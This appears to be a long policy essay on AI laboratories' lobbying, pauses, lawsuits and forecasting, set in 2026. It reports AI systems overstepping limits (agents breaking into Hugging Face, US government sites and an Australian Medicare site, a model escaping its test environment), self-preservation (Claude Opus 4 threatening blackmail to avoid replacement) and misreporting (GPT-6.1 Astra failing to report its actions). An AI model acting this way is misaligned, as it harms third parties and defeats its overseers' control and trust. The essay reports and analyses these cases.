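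Opponents' efforts to influence policy give a lab a fair reason to speak publicly, but a weaker reason to spend money. A false claim calls for a public correction, which costs little and leaves others free to judge. If an opponent spends $10 million, the lab may feel it has to match that, and each side can then use the other's spending to justify its own. Citizens who spend nothing end up with a smaller share of the attention.

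Another reply is that elected officials have asked the laboratories for help. In a September 2026 statement published by the New York State Assembly, five legislators from New York, Illinois and California told the laboratories that they have "the technical expertise and the moral responsibility" to act. They asked the companies to negotiate a pacing framework among themselves immediately, with independent verification, because AI was likely to move faster than government. They added that this would not replace action by states, Congress or international bodies. The legislators did not ask for advice on legislation, which limits the support their statement gives this reply.

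Palazzo and Scherer could support that request because it comes from public officials who admit that they cannot act fast enough, and because it includes outside checks. Hussain and Moriarty would presumably object that it asks companies to settle a public question among themselves. The five legislators also cannot confer a mandate, since their legislatures never voted on the statement, and they cannot exempt the companies from federal competition law. But their request can weaken the complaint that the laboratories are intervening uninvited.

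Testimony is a better example of invited expertise. When Altman and Amodei appeared before the Senate in 2023, senators chose the subject, asked the questions in public and could call other witnesses who disagreed. A company that answers on those terms is still close to what Hussain and Moriarty call a functionary, even if it gives an opinion when a senator asks for one.

The last reply is that few others can do the job. This is true of supplying some facts about unreleased models, but less true of making arguments. Tran and colleagues found that universities and civil society groups already send the government better-sourced comments on AI than businesses do. Employees can speak as citizens, using their own time and money, which even Friedman would allow. Former insiders such as Helen Toner can describe the companies without needing their permission.

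Campaign groups are also unelected. In a 2013 article, the political theorist Jennifer Rubenstein argued that a charity like Oxfam should be judged by whether it misuses its power, not by whether it was elected. This test is fairer to AI laboratories than requiring an electoral mandate they could never get, but it is also demanding, because they have more power to misuse. They sell AI, hold the evidence about it and fund some of the people who study it. Hussain and Moriarty concede that campaign groups may fail to represent some legitimate interests, so replacing companies with charities would not by itself ensure that everyone is represented.

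A laboratory that regrets the shortage of other advocates can help reduce it. It could give university researchers and public-interest groups access to its models, let them publish without its approval, and refer legislators to them for a second opinion. If it lobbies heavily but keeps the evidence to itself, it contributes to the shortage it uses to justify its lobbying.

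## Two other answers: wait for evidence, or stop building

Critics who otherwise agree on little think a laboratory could give its evidence to universities, stay out of elections and still get its main duty wrong. Some think nobody can yet write good rules for advanced AI, so a company that presses for them early will probably get bad ones. Others think a company that believes its own warnings should stop building the technology, and that lobbying for a law is a way to put off stopping.

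### AI as normal technology

The best-known argument for patience is *AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025). They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society, and argue that it need not be treated as a new species. They present this view as a description of today's AI, a forecast for the foreseeable future and advice on how to treat it.

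The forecast separates invention, innovation and diffusion. In an example from Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship, a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool that uses it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when law firms adopt the tool. Most progress in generative AI so far has been in invention. Diffusion takes longer because people have to reorganise their work. Factory owners needed about forty years to benefit much from electricity because they first had to redesign their factories around it.

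Caution slows diffusion further where mistakes are dangerous. Epic, which sells software to American hospitals, offered a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals. One sign it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting what doctors already knew. Failures like this make hospitals and their regulators careful, which gives society time to correct its errors.

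Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want governments to build resilience instead of relying on a forecast. For example, better email filters will help against fraudulent emails no matter which model turns out to write the most convincing ones. They are much more sceptical of rules that restrict who may build powerful models, because such rules would concentrate the technology in a few companies whose failures would then affect everyone. Their view implies that a laboratory should publish what it knows about how people use its products and keep superintelligence out of its legislative agenda.

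*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025) has since clarified the thesis. It called it strange that interest in the original essay surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people, and argued that anyone who revises a view of AI's whole future because of one product probably had poor evidence to begin with. A joint essay with members of the AI Futures Project, whose forecasts are among the most dramatic in the field, followed two months later. Both sides agreed that a strong form of AGI, if it arrived soon, would not be a normal technology. They also agreed that transparency and auditing are useful and that governments need to be able to track AI progress, so even these sceptics do not want governments to wait before gathering evidence.

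*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, which may explain its readership but doesn't refute its argument. The attack on Hugging Face is a better objection. Slow diffusion protects people when harm depends on somebody adopting a product, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any hospital or bank had the chance to be cautious about them. AI research inside the laboratories also avoids the delay, because a company can start using a tool the day it invents it. The normal-technology view is convincing about jobs, medicine and law, but much less so about hacking and self-improvement, the dangers that prompted Amodei's call for a slowdown.

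### Gradual release as preparation

OpenAI has long argued that society learns about AI by using it. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (February 2023), Altman wrote that a gradual transition gives people, policymakers and institutions time to understand the technology, adapt the economy and put regulation in place. On this view, legislators learn more from a series of slightly better models than from briefings. If a laboratory kept building models but stopped releasing them, the public would later face one large jump in capability.

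Experience supports part of this argument. The EU reworked its AI Act after millions of people had tried ChatGPT, and the Senate invited Altman to testify six months after its release. But the argument also depends on institutions adapting between releases. OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 in June 2026, had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September, and planned GPT-6.1 for October, which is roughly one model every two months. Illinois will take almost eighteen months to go from signing its law to the first audits. At OpenAI's pace, about nine models would come out in that time, though not all would be large improvements.

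A government can also slow the release itself. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with customers approved one by one. This more fine-grained form of gradual release could let companies that defend important systems get the model before most attackers do. It also gives the government some control over how fast the model comes out.

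Neither version prepares anyone for a model that nobody outside the company has used. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the model that escaped from OpenAI's test environment in July was unreleased. If the most dangerous period comes before release, the public cannot learn about these systems by using them, so it needs to hear about them while they are still inside the laboratory.

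### Rules about the wrong things

Amodei has conceded a good deal to those who want to wait. He wrote in his January essay that in a fast-moving field it is "very easy to set rules about the wrong things" (quoted in Frazier 2026, *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*). This happened with Anthropic's own safety policy, where by his account most of the effort went to requirements that hardly mattered.

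Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, gives the example of legislators in Utah and Washington who want companies that offer AI companions to remind users, sometimes as often as every hour, that they are talking to a machine. Nobody knows whether this works, and people may learn to ignore the reminders, including the important ones. Frazier recommends that such laws require data to be collected on their effects and expire unless the legislature renews them.

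These are good reasons not to set detailed requirements early, but they don't apply equally to every early law. A duty to report incidents, for instance, doesn't require legislators to predict what incidents will occur.

Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, doubts that governments should write the technical rules at all. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* explains how a law that covers AI models above a fixed threshold can go out of date. As the frontier advances, the law gradually comes to cover smaller firms whose models are no longer remarkable. It can also miss new kinds of model, such as "reasoning" models, which get much of their ability from a later stage of training. Some of these reached the frontier without crossing thresholds that predated them.

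Ball also expects any given capability to become about ten times cheaper within a year. A law that applied only to models costing over $100 million to train would not cover an equally capable model a year later, when it might cost $10 million. Ball would rather regulate the companies at the frontier, including their research practices and the models they use internally.

He proposes that the government authorise several private bodies to certify AI developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Certification would be voluntary, and certified developers would be protected from civil lawsuits over harm that users cause by misusing their models. The private bodies could revise their standards faster than a legislature can, and competition between them might reveal which approach works best.

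Whether developers would join depends on how much they fear being sued. Suppose certification costs a developer $20 million a year, and its lawyers estimate a 1% chance each year that it will have to pay $5 billion over misuse. The protection is worth $50 million a year, so the developer joins. If the chance is only 0.1%, because courts seldom hold developers liable for what users do, the protection is worth $5 million a year and the developer stays out. A small, reckless developer has even less reason to join, because it couldn't pay $5 billion.

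Developers might also choose the most lenient certifier. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this, with the government supervising the private certifiers, but the government would then need much of the expertise that the scheme was meant to let it do without. The protection also would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI was running its own test and no user had misused the agents. Ordinary liability would still have to deter that kind of accident.

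Ball's scheme needs a statute, so a laboratory that preferred it would still have to ask legislators to set up a process for making rules and leave the content of those rules to others.

### Radical Optionality

In *Radical Optionality* (2026), Winter and Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI propose that governments prepare to regulate AI without yet deciding how. They assume that AI as transformative as the Industrial Revolution may arrive within ten years, that nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to govern it, that governments will inevitably oversee a technology with such military importance, and that the institutions they need for this will take years to build. They therefore argue that governments should avoid heavy rules for now and spend freely on the ability to regulate well later.

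They reject leaving AI to the market because that position depends on doubting that AI will become very powerful. Hardly anyone, for example, thinks private individuals should be free to buy nuclear weapons. But they also distrust early, detailed rules. Congress tried to control home taping with the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, and the personal computer made most of that law obsolete almost at once. The US's hands-off approach to the early internet looks better in hindsight.

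Preparation should appeal even to companies that dislike regulation, because an unprepared government may act harshly in a panic. Winter and Bullock recommend reporting requirements, protection for whistleblowers, secure ways for allied governments to share information, and legal definitions that officials can update quickly. They also want governments to build the capacity to test models before release, and to publish voluntary standards for protecting model weights from theft. The state laws already include some of this, but it is easier to enact definitions and reporting duties than to recruit competent testers.

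The "radical" part is the budget, since Winter and Bullock think governments should spend an almost unlimited amount on such measures. They write that even if there is a 95% chance that the money is wasted, a 5% chance of some benefit would justify the cost a thousand times over. This conclusion is too hasty, because it depends on the size of the benefit. A $1 billion programme with a 5% chance of success breaks even if success is worth $20 billion. To justify its cost a thousand times over, success would have to be worth $20 trillion. A smooth transition to advanced AI might be worth that much, but one testing office would deserve credit for only part of it. Still, the programme is worth funding if success is worth more than $20 billion, which is a small sum compared with the damage that Amodei fears from a botnet.

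The harder problem is deciding when preparation is no longer enough. Winter and Bullock accept that firm rules may become necessary once serious dangers appear. Some people would say such dangers appeared in 2026, when Mythos found thousands of software flaws and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Others would point out that nobody was hurt. Even after legislators agree that rules are needed, they have to write the law and wait for it to take effect. A legislature could shorten that delay by giving an agency a standby power now, for example to block a release if tests show that a model can take over computer networks unaided. The agency could work out the details of the tests later.

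A laboratory that followed this advice would lobby for public testers, reporting duties and flexible legal powers, and would mostly stay out of arguments over the final rules. This agenda is also easier to defend against the charge of regulatory capture, because an agency that can test models itself does not have to rely on a laboratory's own results.

### The demand to stop

Winter and Bullock also reject a ban on developing frontier AI. They think research would almost certainly continue in authoritarian states, and that powerful AI might prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war. In April 2026 they wrote that a treaty against frontier development had no realistic chance of becoming law soon.

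People who want a halt often start from the companies' own estimates. In 2025, Amodei put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at 1 in 4 (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). No regulator would license an airliner with a 1 in 4 chance of crashing, even though its passengers choose to board. The figure is one executive's guess, and "really, really badly" may include outcomes short of extinction. But no regulator would accept even a tenth of that risk, 2.5%, in an aircraft.

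The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) considers the danger far greater than that. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and its president, Nate Soares, argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, whoever built it. They want an international agreement that stops the work everywhere. PauseAI, a campaign group founded in 2023, also wants a treaty, but one that would pause the work only until developers know how to build such systems safely and keep them under democratic control.

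This explains Soares's complaint about the employees' July letter. If the danger is as great as MIRI believes, people inside the laboratories should demand a halt, but the signatories asked only for the means to slow down.

MIRI and PauseAI also campaign for policy, since a worldwide halt requires governments to agree to one and somebody has to persuade them. The two groups disagree with Amodei about what to ask for and whether a company may keep building AI while it asks.

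Employees can stop building AI even if their company doesn't. Some resigned from OpenAI in 2026, and former researchers published warnings that spread widely. Altman then told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary safety pause with its rivals (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). OpenAI had also just disclosed serious security incidents, so the resignations may not have been decisive. Still, resigning can both influence a company and inform the public, and it requires a much greater personal sacrifice than signing a letter.

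### If others would build it anyway

Anthropic's standard reply is that if it stopped alone, others would take the lead. In a statement that Frazier quotes, the company calls its work "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, Anthropic would rather have safety-focused developers at the frontier than leave it to developers who care less about safety.

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar case in 1973. George, a chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, needs work, and a colleague offers him a job developing them. If George refuses, a more zealous chemist will take the post. Someone who counts only consequences will probably tell George to accept. Williams thought this reasoning missed something important, because each of us is specially responsible for what we ourselves do, and George would have to act against convictions central to his life.

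Unlike George, Anthropic's founders do not object to the technology itself, so building it does not go against their convictions. But they added a new competitor to the race, whereas George would fill a job that already exists. Amodei himself accepts that being ahead speeds up the field, while George's refusal would not make the zealous chemist work any faster.

Even someone who counts only consequences needs to estimate how Anthropic's leaving the race would change the chance of disaster. Suppose that chance is 25% while Anthropic stays. Anthropic should leave if its departure would calm the race and lower the chance to 24%, but stay if its departure would put a careless company in front and raise the chance to 26%. Nobody can measure such a small difference, and Anthropic has a financial interest in staying.

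Governments make the same argument about countries. In September, President Trump said the US would not be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China "by a lot" and would keep it that way (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). A large lead is a reason to think the US could slow down for a while without falling behind. Trump had also just agreed with President Xi Jinping to share information on AI dangers and coordinate safety efforts. This suggests that the two countries can discuss the problem, though the agreement is far from a halt.

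If the reply succeeds, it supports a common rule like the one that changed the two-laboratory game. A company that cites its rivals as the reason for continuing cannot fairly do nothing to help restrain them all. The argument for stopping therefore strengthens the case for advocacy by a laboratory that keeps building.

### The November lawsuit

On 12 November 2026, four non-profit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models. The groups, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, argue in their complaint that "no other industry is allowed to treat its own development of unsafe products" as inevitable, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*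 (2026).

The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law. The complaint names five practices that it considers unlawful, which Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists:

- letting AI systems improve themselves recursively
- developing AGI or superintelligence
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
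- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

The groups also call the companies' conduct a public nuisance, meaning harm to the public's health or enjoyment of property. They say they had to divert resources from planned work to deal with the threat. Only someone who has lost money or property can sue under the law, but in 2023 California's Supreme Court accepted that an organisation's diverted staff time can count as such a loss.

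The lawsuit avoids one weakness of a single company stopping alone, since a court order would bind five of the leading American developers at once. The order would not directly restrain Chinese companies or anyone else outside the case. The judge would also have to decide what counts as a new frontier model and when, if ever, work could resume, without an expert agency to help. The request for a general halt is harder to support than a complaint about hacking, which has already happened. A court could order the companies to keep their agents out of other people's computers without forbidding them to train a model.

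Some state governments have asked for less. In September, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight other states sued the company in October, seeking a ban on self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values. OpenAI told Florida that safety policies should cover the whole industry, "not just one company". The November lawsuit comes closer to meeting that standard than either of the states' cases.

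The complaint uses the executives' warnings as evidence against their companies. It quotes Amodei's 1 in 4 estimate and Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world. Critics can fairly ask why the companies kept building after giving such warnings. But if a warning is likely to reappear in a lawsuit, lawyers will advise executives to say less, and the public may get less of the candour that a duty to warn requires. A law requiring risk reports would help, because a company could not then protect itself by keeping quiet.

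No court had ruled on the non-profits' case by mid-November. Companies can also be sued for slowing down together. Bot Mutiny, citing CBS News, mentions a separate lawsuit that accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI company of illegally agreeing to slow AI development.

### OpenAI's pauses and the model it shelved

OpenAI tested parts of this argument in 2026 by halting its training twice and then withholding a finished model.

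| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's decision | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| July | Halts training | Disclosure of the Hugging Face attack |
| 18 August | Publishes its plans for pacing development | Signs that its coming model, Astra, may have critical hacking abilities |
| By 11 September | Launches GPT-6 Astra | – |
| 25 September | Announces a second halt in training | Its agents had acted beyond their instructions on US government websites |
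| 28 September | Shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in safety tests |
| 1 October | Resumes training | Tighter security and no internet access |

*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that GPT-6.1 had become more persistent at completing tasks but did not meet OpenAI's standard for avoiding unauthorised behaviour. According to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026), it did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one testing whether it stayed within its permissions and the other whether it reported its actions properly.

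Withholding the model shortly before its planned release was a real decision, but it is weak evidence that a company can give up the race. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold the model back, since customers do not want an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did. OpenAI announced the decision at a time of intense public pressure, one day before AI executives were due to meet Trump. Altman had said earlier that month that focusing on safety would have a cost but would be worth it to maintain confidence in American AI companies, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026). OpenAI had already released GPT-6 Astra, and it released a successor to the shelved model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, as Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195*.

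Holding back a release also does nothing about risks inside the company. An unreleased model can still write code or help with research there, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had not been released publicly.

The halts in training are better evidence, because they show that one laboratory can interrupt development without waiting for its rivals. But they were short. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that the second lasted 11 days, although only six days separate the announcement from the restart. According to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI did not say publicly that training had resumed until 23 October. Until then, outsiders could not have told whether the company was still keeping its promise, which is a practical reason to have independent evaluators inside the company.

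A laboratory that stops alone can pause for about as long as its lead before a competitor overtakes it. A pause of 11 days uses up roughly a tenth of a four-month lead, or more than a third of a one-month lead. Fear of losing the lead is therefore a poor reason for the leading company to refuse a short pause, but a stronger reason to refuse a halt of a year or more, which no leading laboratory has tried.

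OpenAI now proposes that laboratories commit in advance to stopping under certain conditions. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and Brockman call it imperative to keep building smarter AI but want limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards are adequate at each of a series of thresholds before going further. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the post, reports that OpenAI describes its own pause as costly and argues that a laboratory that holds back alone can fall behind.

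Such a commitment could satisfy some people who want a halt, since a company would have to stop when it could not show that continuing was safe. It would also address the company's worry about rivals if they accepted the same limits. But the proposal leaves open where the first threshold lies and what evidence would be enough to pass it. Until somebody settles both questions, each laboratory will keep deciding for itself when its next model is too dangerous to train.

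## Whether laboratories can judge what society is ready for

To decide whether a model is too dangerous to train or release, a laboratory has to know both what the model can do and how hospitals, courts, employers and government agencies will cope with it. A company that knows more about its model than anyone else may still not know how long a hospital can treat patients without computers.

### Knowing the model and knowing the institutions

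Laboratories know more about their models than outsiders do because they have access to them first. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes tests that the company ran before release, including tests of coding, computer use and "reward hacking", in which a model scores well without doing the task properly. Outsiders learned from this publication that, in one test, Opus 4 read emails suggesting that a new system would soon replace it and threatened to reveal an extramarital affair of the engineer in charge.

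The companies also keep records of what their models have done. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts, which nobody outside the company could have done, and found four models that had reached the open internet during testing, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the real internet, where one of them attacked a company's website in four separate runs.

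Laboratories have a rough method for predicting AI progress. In his *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), Amodei told senators that multiplying the number of chips used to train an AI system, their speed, and the effectiveness of the algorithms gives a rough measure of the system's power. He thought the number of chips was growing two- to fivefold a year, their speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient each year. Together these rates imply growth of roughly 6 to 20 times a year, or 180 to 8,000 times over three years. That range is very wide and can't be used to predict which abilities will appear, but it gave Amodei good reason to expect large advances by 2026.

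Nobody has a comparable method for institutions. Suppose a small-claims court receives 1,000 cases a month and can decide 1,000. If an AI model makes claims so easy to write that people file 1,300 a month, the backlog grows by 300 cases a month, and after a year a new claimant waits about three and a half months longer. The developer may know how much easier its model makes filing a claim, but it is the court that knows how many cases it can decide and whether it has the money for another judge.

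Laboratories know something about society's readiness for AI. They employ economists and former officials, and they hear about some of the problems from the hospitals and governments they sell to. But those hospitals and governments have their own experts, and much better records of their own work. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called it "deeply unclear" whether our social and political systems are mature enough for the power that AI will give them.

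### A hospital under attack

Readiness is easier to assess for one danger at a time. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) define adaptation as reducing the harm expected from AI without changing which capabilities exist or how widely they have spread. They compare it to adapting to climate change rather than cutting emissions.

"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" describes harm as a chain of events. Somebody develops a capability, it spreads, and somebody uses it dangerously, causing an initial harm that then has wider effects. A laboratory has most control over the first two steps, because it can decline to build a model or restrict who gets it. The rest of society can act later in the chain by making the dangerous use harder (avoidance), stopping it from succeeding (defence), or limiting the damage afterwards (remedy).

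Later action matters more as AI gets cheaper. The computing to train GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. So holding back a model gives hospitals some time, but others will eventually build something similar.

Bernardi and colleagues work through an AI-assisted attack on critical infrastructure as one of their examples. The table applies their approach to a hospital and adds who is likely to know most about each stage.

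| Stage | At the hospital | Possible response | Who knows most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous use | Criminals use an AI model to look for a way into the network | Avoid: detect intruders early, prosecute across borders | The laboratory, about how much the model helps; the police, about the criminals |
| Initial harm | Malicious software locks the patient records | Defend: repair flaws, use AI to find them first, share warnings | The hospital's computer staff |
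| Wider impact | Staff cancel operations and turn ambulances away | Remedy: backup systems, rapid repair plans, compensation | Doctors, nurses and emergency planners |

A hypothetical example shows how the stages combine. Suppose criminals make 10 serious attempts a year on a group of hospitals, 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success shuts down the computers for 20 days. The hospitals can expect 10 days of shutdown a year. If a new model lets criminals make four times as many attempts, the expected shutdown rises to 40 days a year.

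Better policing might halve the number of attempts, faster repairs might halve the success rate, and regular practice with backups might halve the length of each shutdown. Any two of these would bring the total back to 10 days, and all three would bring it to 5. The laboratory can help estimate how many more attempts its model makes possible, but it has no special knowledge of how long a hospital takes to restore its records.

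The WannaCry attack of May 2017, which did not involve AI, hit at least a third of the trusts that run England's public hospitals and other health services. Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw it exploited two months earlier. According to the UK's National Audit Office, the health service's own digital agency had inspected 88 of the 236 trusts before the attack, and none had passed. Microsoft understood the flaw, but the agency knew that the hospitals weren't ready and could not force them to act.

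Bernardi and colleagues would call this a lack of institutional capacity. They use "resilience" for a society's ability to keep identifying risks, choosing and carrying out responses, and measuring whether those responses work. An early warning from a laboratory mostly helps with identifying risks. Two American research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, used such foresight well by investing in protecting infrastructure before AI tools for finding software flaws had spread widely. But Bernardi and colleagues note that society took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

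They offer their examples as an aid to brainstorming and make no claim about how likely each danger is. They also do not say how much harm a society could suffer and still count as ready. Ten days of shutdown a year may be tolerable for a clinic that does routine check-ups but not for the only emergency department in a region.

A laboratory and a hospital could learn more together than either alone. The laboratory could use an unreleased model to attack a copy of the hospital's network while the staff practised detecting the attack and working without their computers. They could then measure how often the attacks succeeded and how long a shutdown lasted, at least for that hospital and that model, before criminals had a similar model.

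### Two forecasts and their outcomes

If laboratories can see further ahead than others, their past forecasts should show it. Amodei has made two forecasts that are specific enough to check, and Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, has made a third.

| Date | Forecast | Period | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 July 2023 | Amodei: a "substantial risk" that AI could supply all the missing steps for a biological attack, without suitable safeguards | Systems expected in two to three years, so July 2025 to July 2026 | Period over; result unclear |
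| 28 May 2025 | Amodei: AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% | One to five years, so May 2026 to May 2030 | Period not over |
| July 2026 | McCrory: AI will not make unemployment noticeably higher in a year's time | To July 2027 | Period not over |

Amodei extrapolated the biological forecast from six months of work with biosecurity experts. They found that 2023 models could supply some of the hard-to-find knowledge an attacker would need, but "incompletely and unreliably". The forecast was about what AI would be able to do, not whether anyone would carry out an attack, and it applied only if developers failed to add safeguards.

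Developers did add safeguards, which makes the forecast hard to score. In May 2025, 22 months after the testimony, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections to keep it from helping people make biological and other weapons. Anthropic called this a precaution and had not determined whether the model was capable enough to need them. No large AI-assisted biological attack is publicly known. This could be because the safeguards worked or because the danger was never as great as Amodei thought. Government scientists could test the forecast more fairly by trying the models without their safeguards and publishing a general result that leaves out the dangerous details.

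Amodei did better on computer security, although he said much less about it. He told the senators he suspected that similar misuse might be possible in that field. Mythos, the model that could find thousands of software flaws, appeared 33 months later, within the period he had given.

The jobs forecast appeared in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) as the reporters' paraphrase of an interview. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*. The American labour force is roughly 170 million people, so a rate of 10% would mean about 10 million more unemployed. To reach that rate by May 2030, unemployment would have to rise by around 240,000 people every month. A severe recession could do that, but there is no sign in the current figures that one has begun.

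Three studies from 2026 looked for effects on young workers, who should be the first to suffer if Amodei is right:

- Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford (August 2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers.
- The Banque de France (October 2026), in *Generative AI*, found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. It found no discernible fall in the total number of people employed.
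- Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, as Head Topics (November 2026) reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*.

The American and French results support Amodei's prediction about who would be affected first, but the Canadian result is a reason to suspect that something other than AI explains part of the decline. None of the results shows a loss close to half of all entry-level office jobs. Even the 19% figure measures a gap between groups of workers, and some of the missing workers may have found jobs elsewhere.

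McCrory reached a similar view from inside the company, writing in July that he saw no significant effect of AI on the American labour market (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained*). Unemployment had not risen more among workers whose tasks people often use Claude to automate than among others, although companies were hiring fewer young people for jobs exposed to AI. To find this out, McCrory had to combine Anthropic's usage data with figures from the government's Bureau of Labor Statistics.

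McCrory and Amodei could both turn out to be right, if unemployment stays low until July 2027 and then soars before May 2030. But a legislator who asked Anthropic in the summer of 2026 whether to prepare for mass unemployment would have received quite different advice from Amodei, its chief executive, and McCrory, its head of economics. Amodei's emphasis had also changed. According to Lichtenberg, he suggested in May that when AI automates 90% of a job, people can become ten times as productive at the remaining 10%, but in June he warned again of lasting job losses.

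Amodei's forecasts have so far been more accurate about technology than about employment, which fits the idea that laboratories understand models better than they understand institutions. But two forecasts by one executive are very little evidence, and the employment forecast still has more than three years to run.

Both forecasts would have been more useful with probabilities. Amodei wrote in January that his warnings were not meant to convey certainty "or even likelihood". That is honest, but a labour ministry cannot decide how much to set aside for unemployment benefits from the word "could". If a laboratory gave a 30% chance that unemployment would exceed 10% by May 2030, the ministry could plan for it. Outsiders could also score the forecast later, for instance by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the result, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.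 A 30% forecast gets a penalty of 0.09 if the event doesn't happen and 0.49 if it does. A company's average penalty over many forecasts would show how far to trust its next one.

### Miles Brundage and the readiness team

OpenAI once had a team that worked on readiness, led by Miles Brundage, the company's senior adviser on readiness for AGI until he left in October 2024. In *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, he wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" and that the world wasn't ready either.

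Brundage meant readiness to develop, deploy and govern increasingly capable AI safely and for people's benefit. He left open whether the company and the world would be ready when the time came, which he thought depended on regulation, safety culture and how hard the technical problems proved to be. He also believed that OpenAI's leaders would mostly agree with him.

When Brundage explained why he left OpenAI, he distinguished the company's readiness to manage powerful AI from the world's readiness, which includes the world's ability to regulate OpenAI. He had already told the executives and the board a good deal about the gaps in the company's readiness. He thought he could do more about the world's readiness from outside, where he would be freer to publish and less biased, and where people would be less likely to dismiss his warnings as hype.

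Brundage expected to lose some information by leaving, but thought the public already had enough to justify urgency. He noted that the models inside the laboratories were not far ahead of the publicly available ones. That is less true now that laboratories hold back models such as Mythos. Someone leaving a laboratory today would give up more knowledge of models than Brundage did, but no more knowledge of hospitals or courts.

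OpenAI split up the readiness team when Brundage left. The team's economists moved under OpenAI's new chief economist, and the other members joined other teams. Brundage arranged to transfer some projects to a new "mission alignment" team under Joshua Achiam, but OpenAI later disbanded that team too and moved its seven employees elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Achiam became the company's "chief futurist" and had left by August 2026, as Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported.

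Readiness is a long-term problem, but two successive teams that dealt with it lasted no more than a few years. The work may have continued elsewhere in the company, and a team's disappearance doesn't prove that nobody cares about its subject. Still, governments that rely on a laboratory's view of readiness should remember that the company can reassign the people who hold that view at any time. Brundage now runs AVERI, an independent institute for research on verifying and evaluating AI, according to Lawfare's *Miles Brundage*.

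### How quickly laboratories report their own failures

A laboratory that learns of a danger first can help others only if it tells them in time. Two incidents in the summer of 2026 show how long disclosure can take.

Early on 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending in Australia. After failing to get non-public data from one government body, it broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages released in parliament to reconstruct what happened next.

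OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The company told the responsible agency, Services Australia, on 10 September. The delay was 83 days in all, and for at least 29 of them OpenAI knew what had happened. The first 54 days may reflect how hard it is to find one break-in among billions of runs, but the last 29 are much harder to excuse. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, but the website still had a flaw that others could have used.

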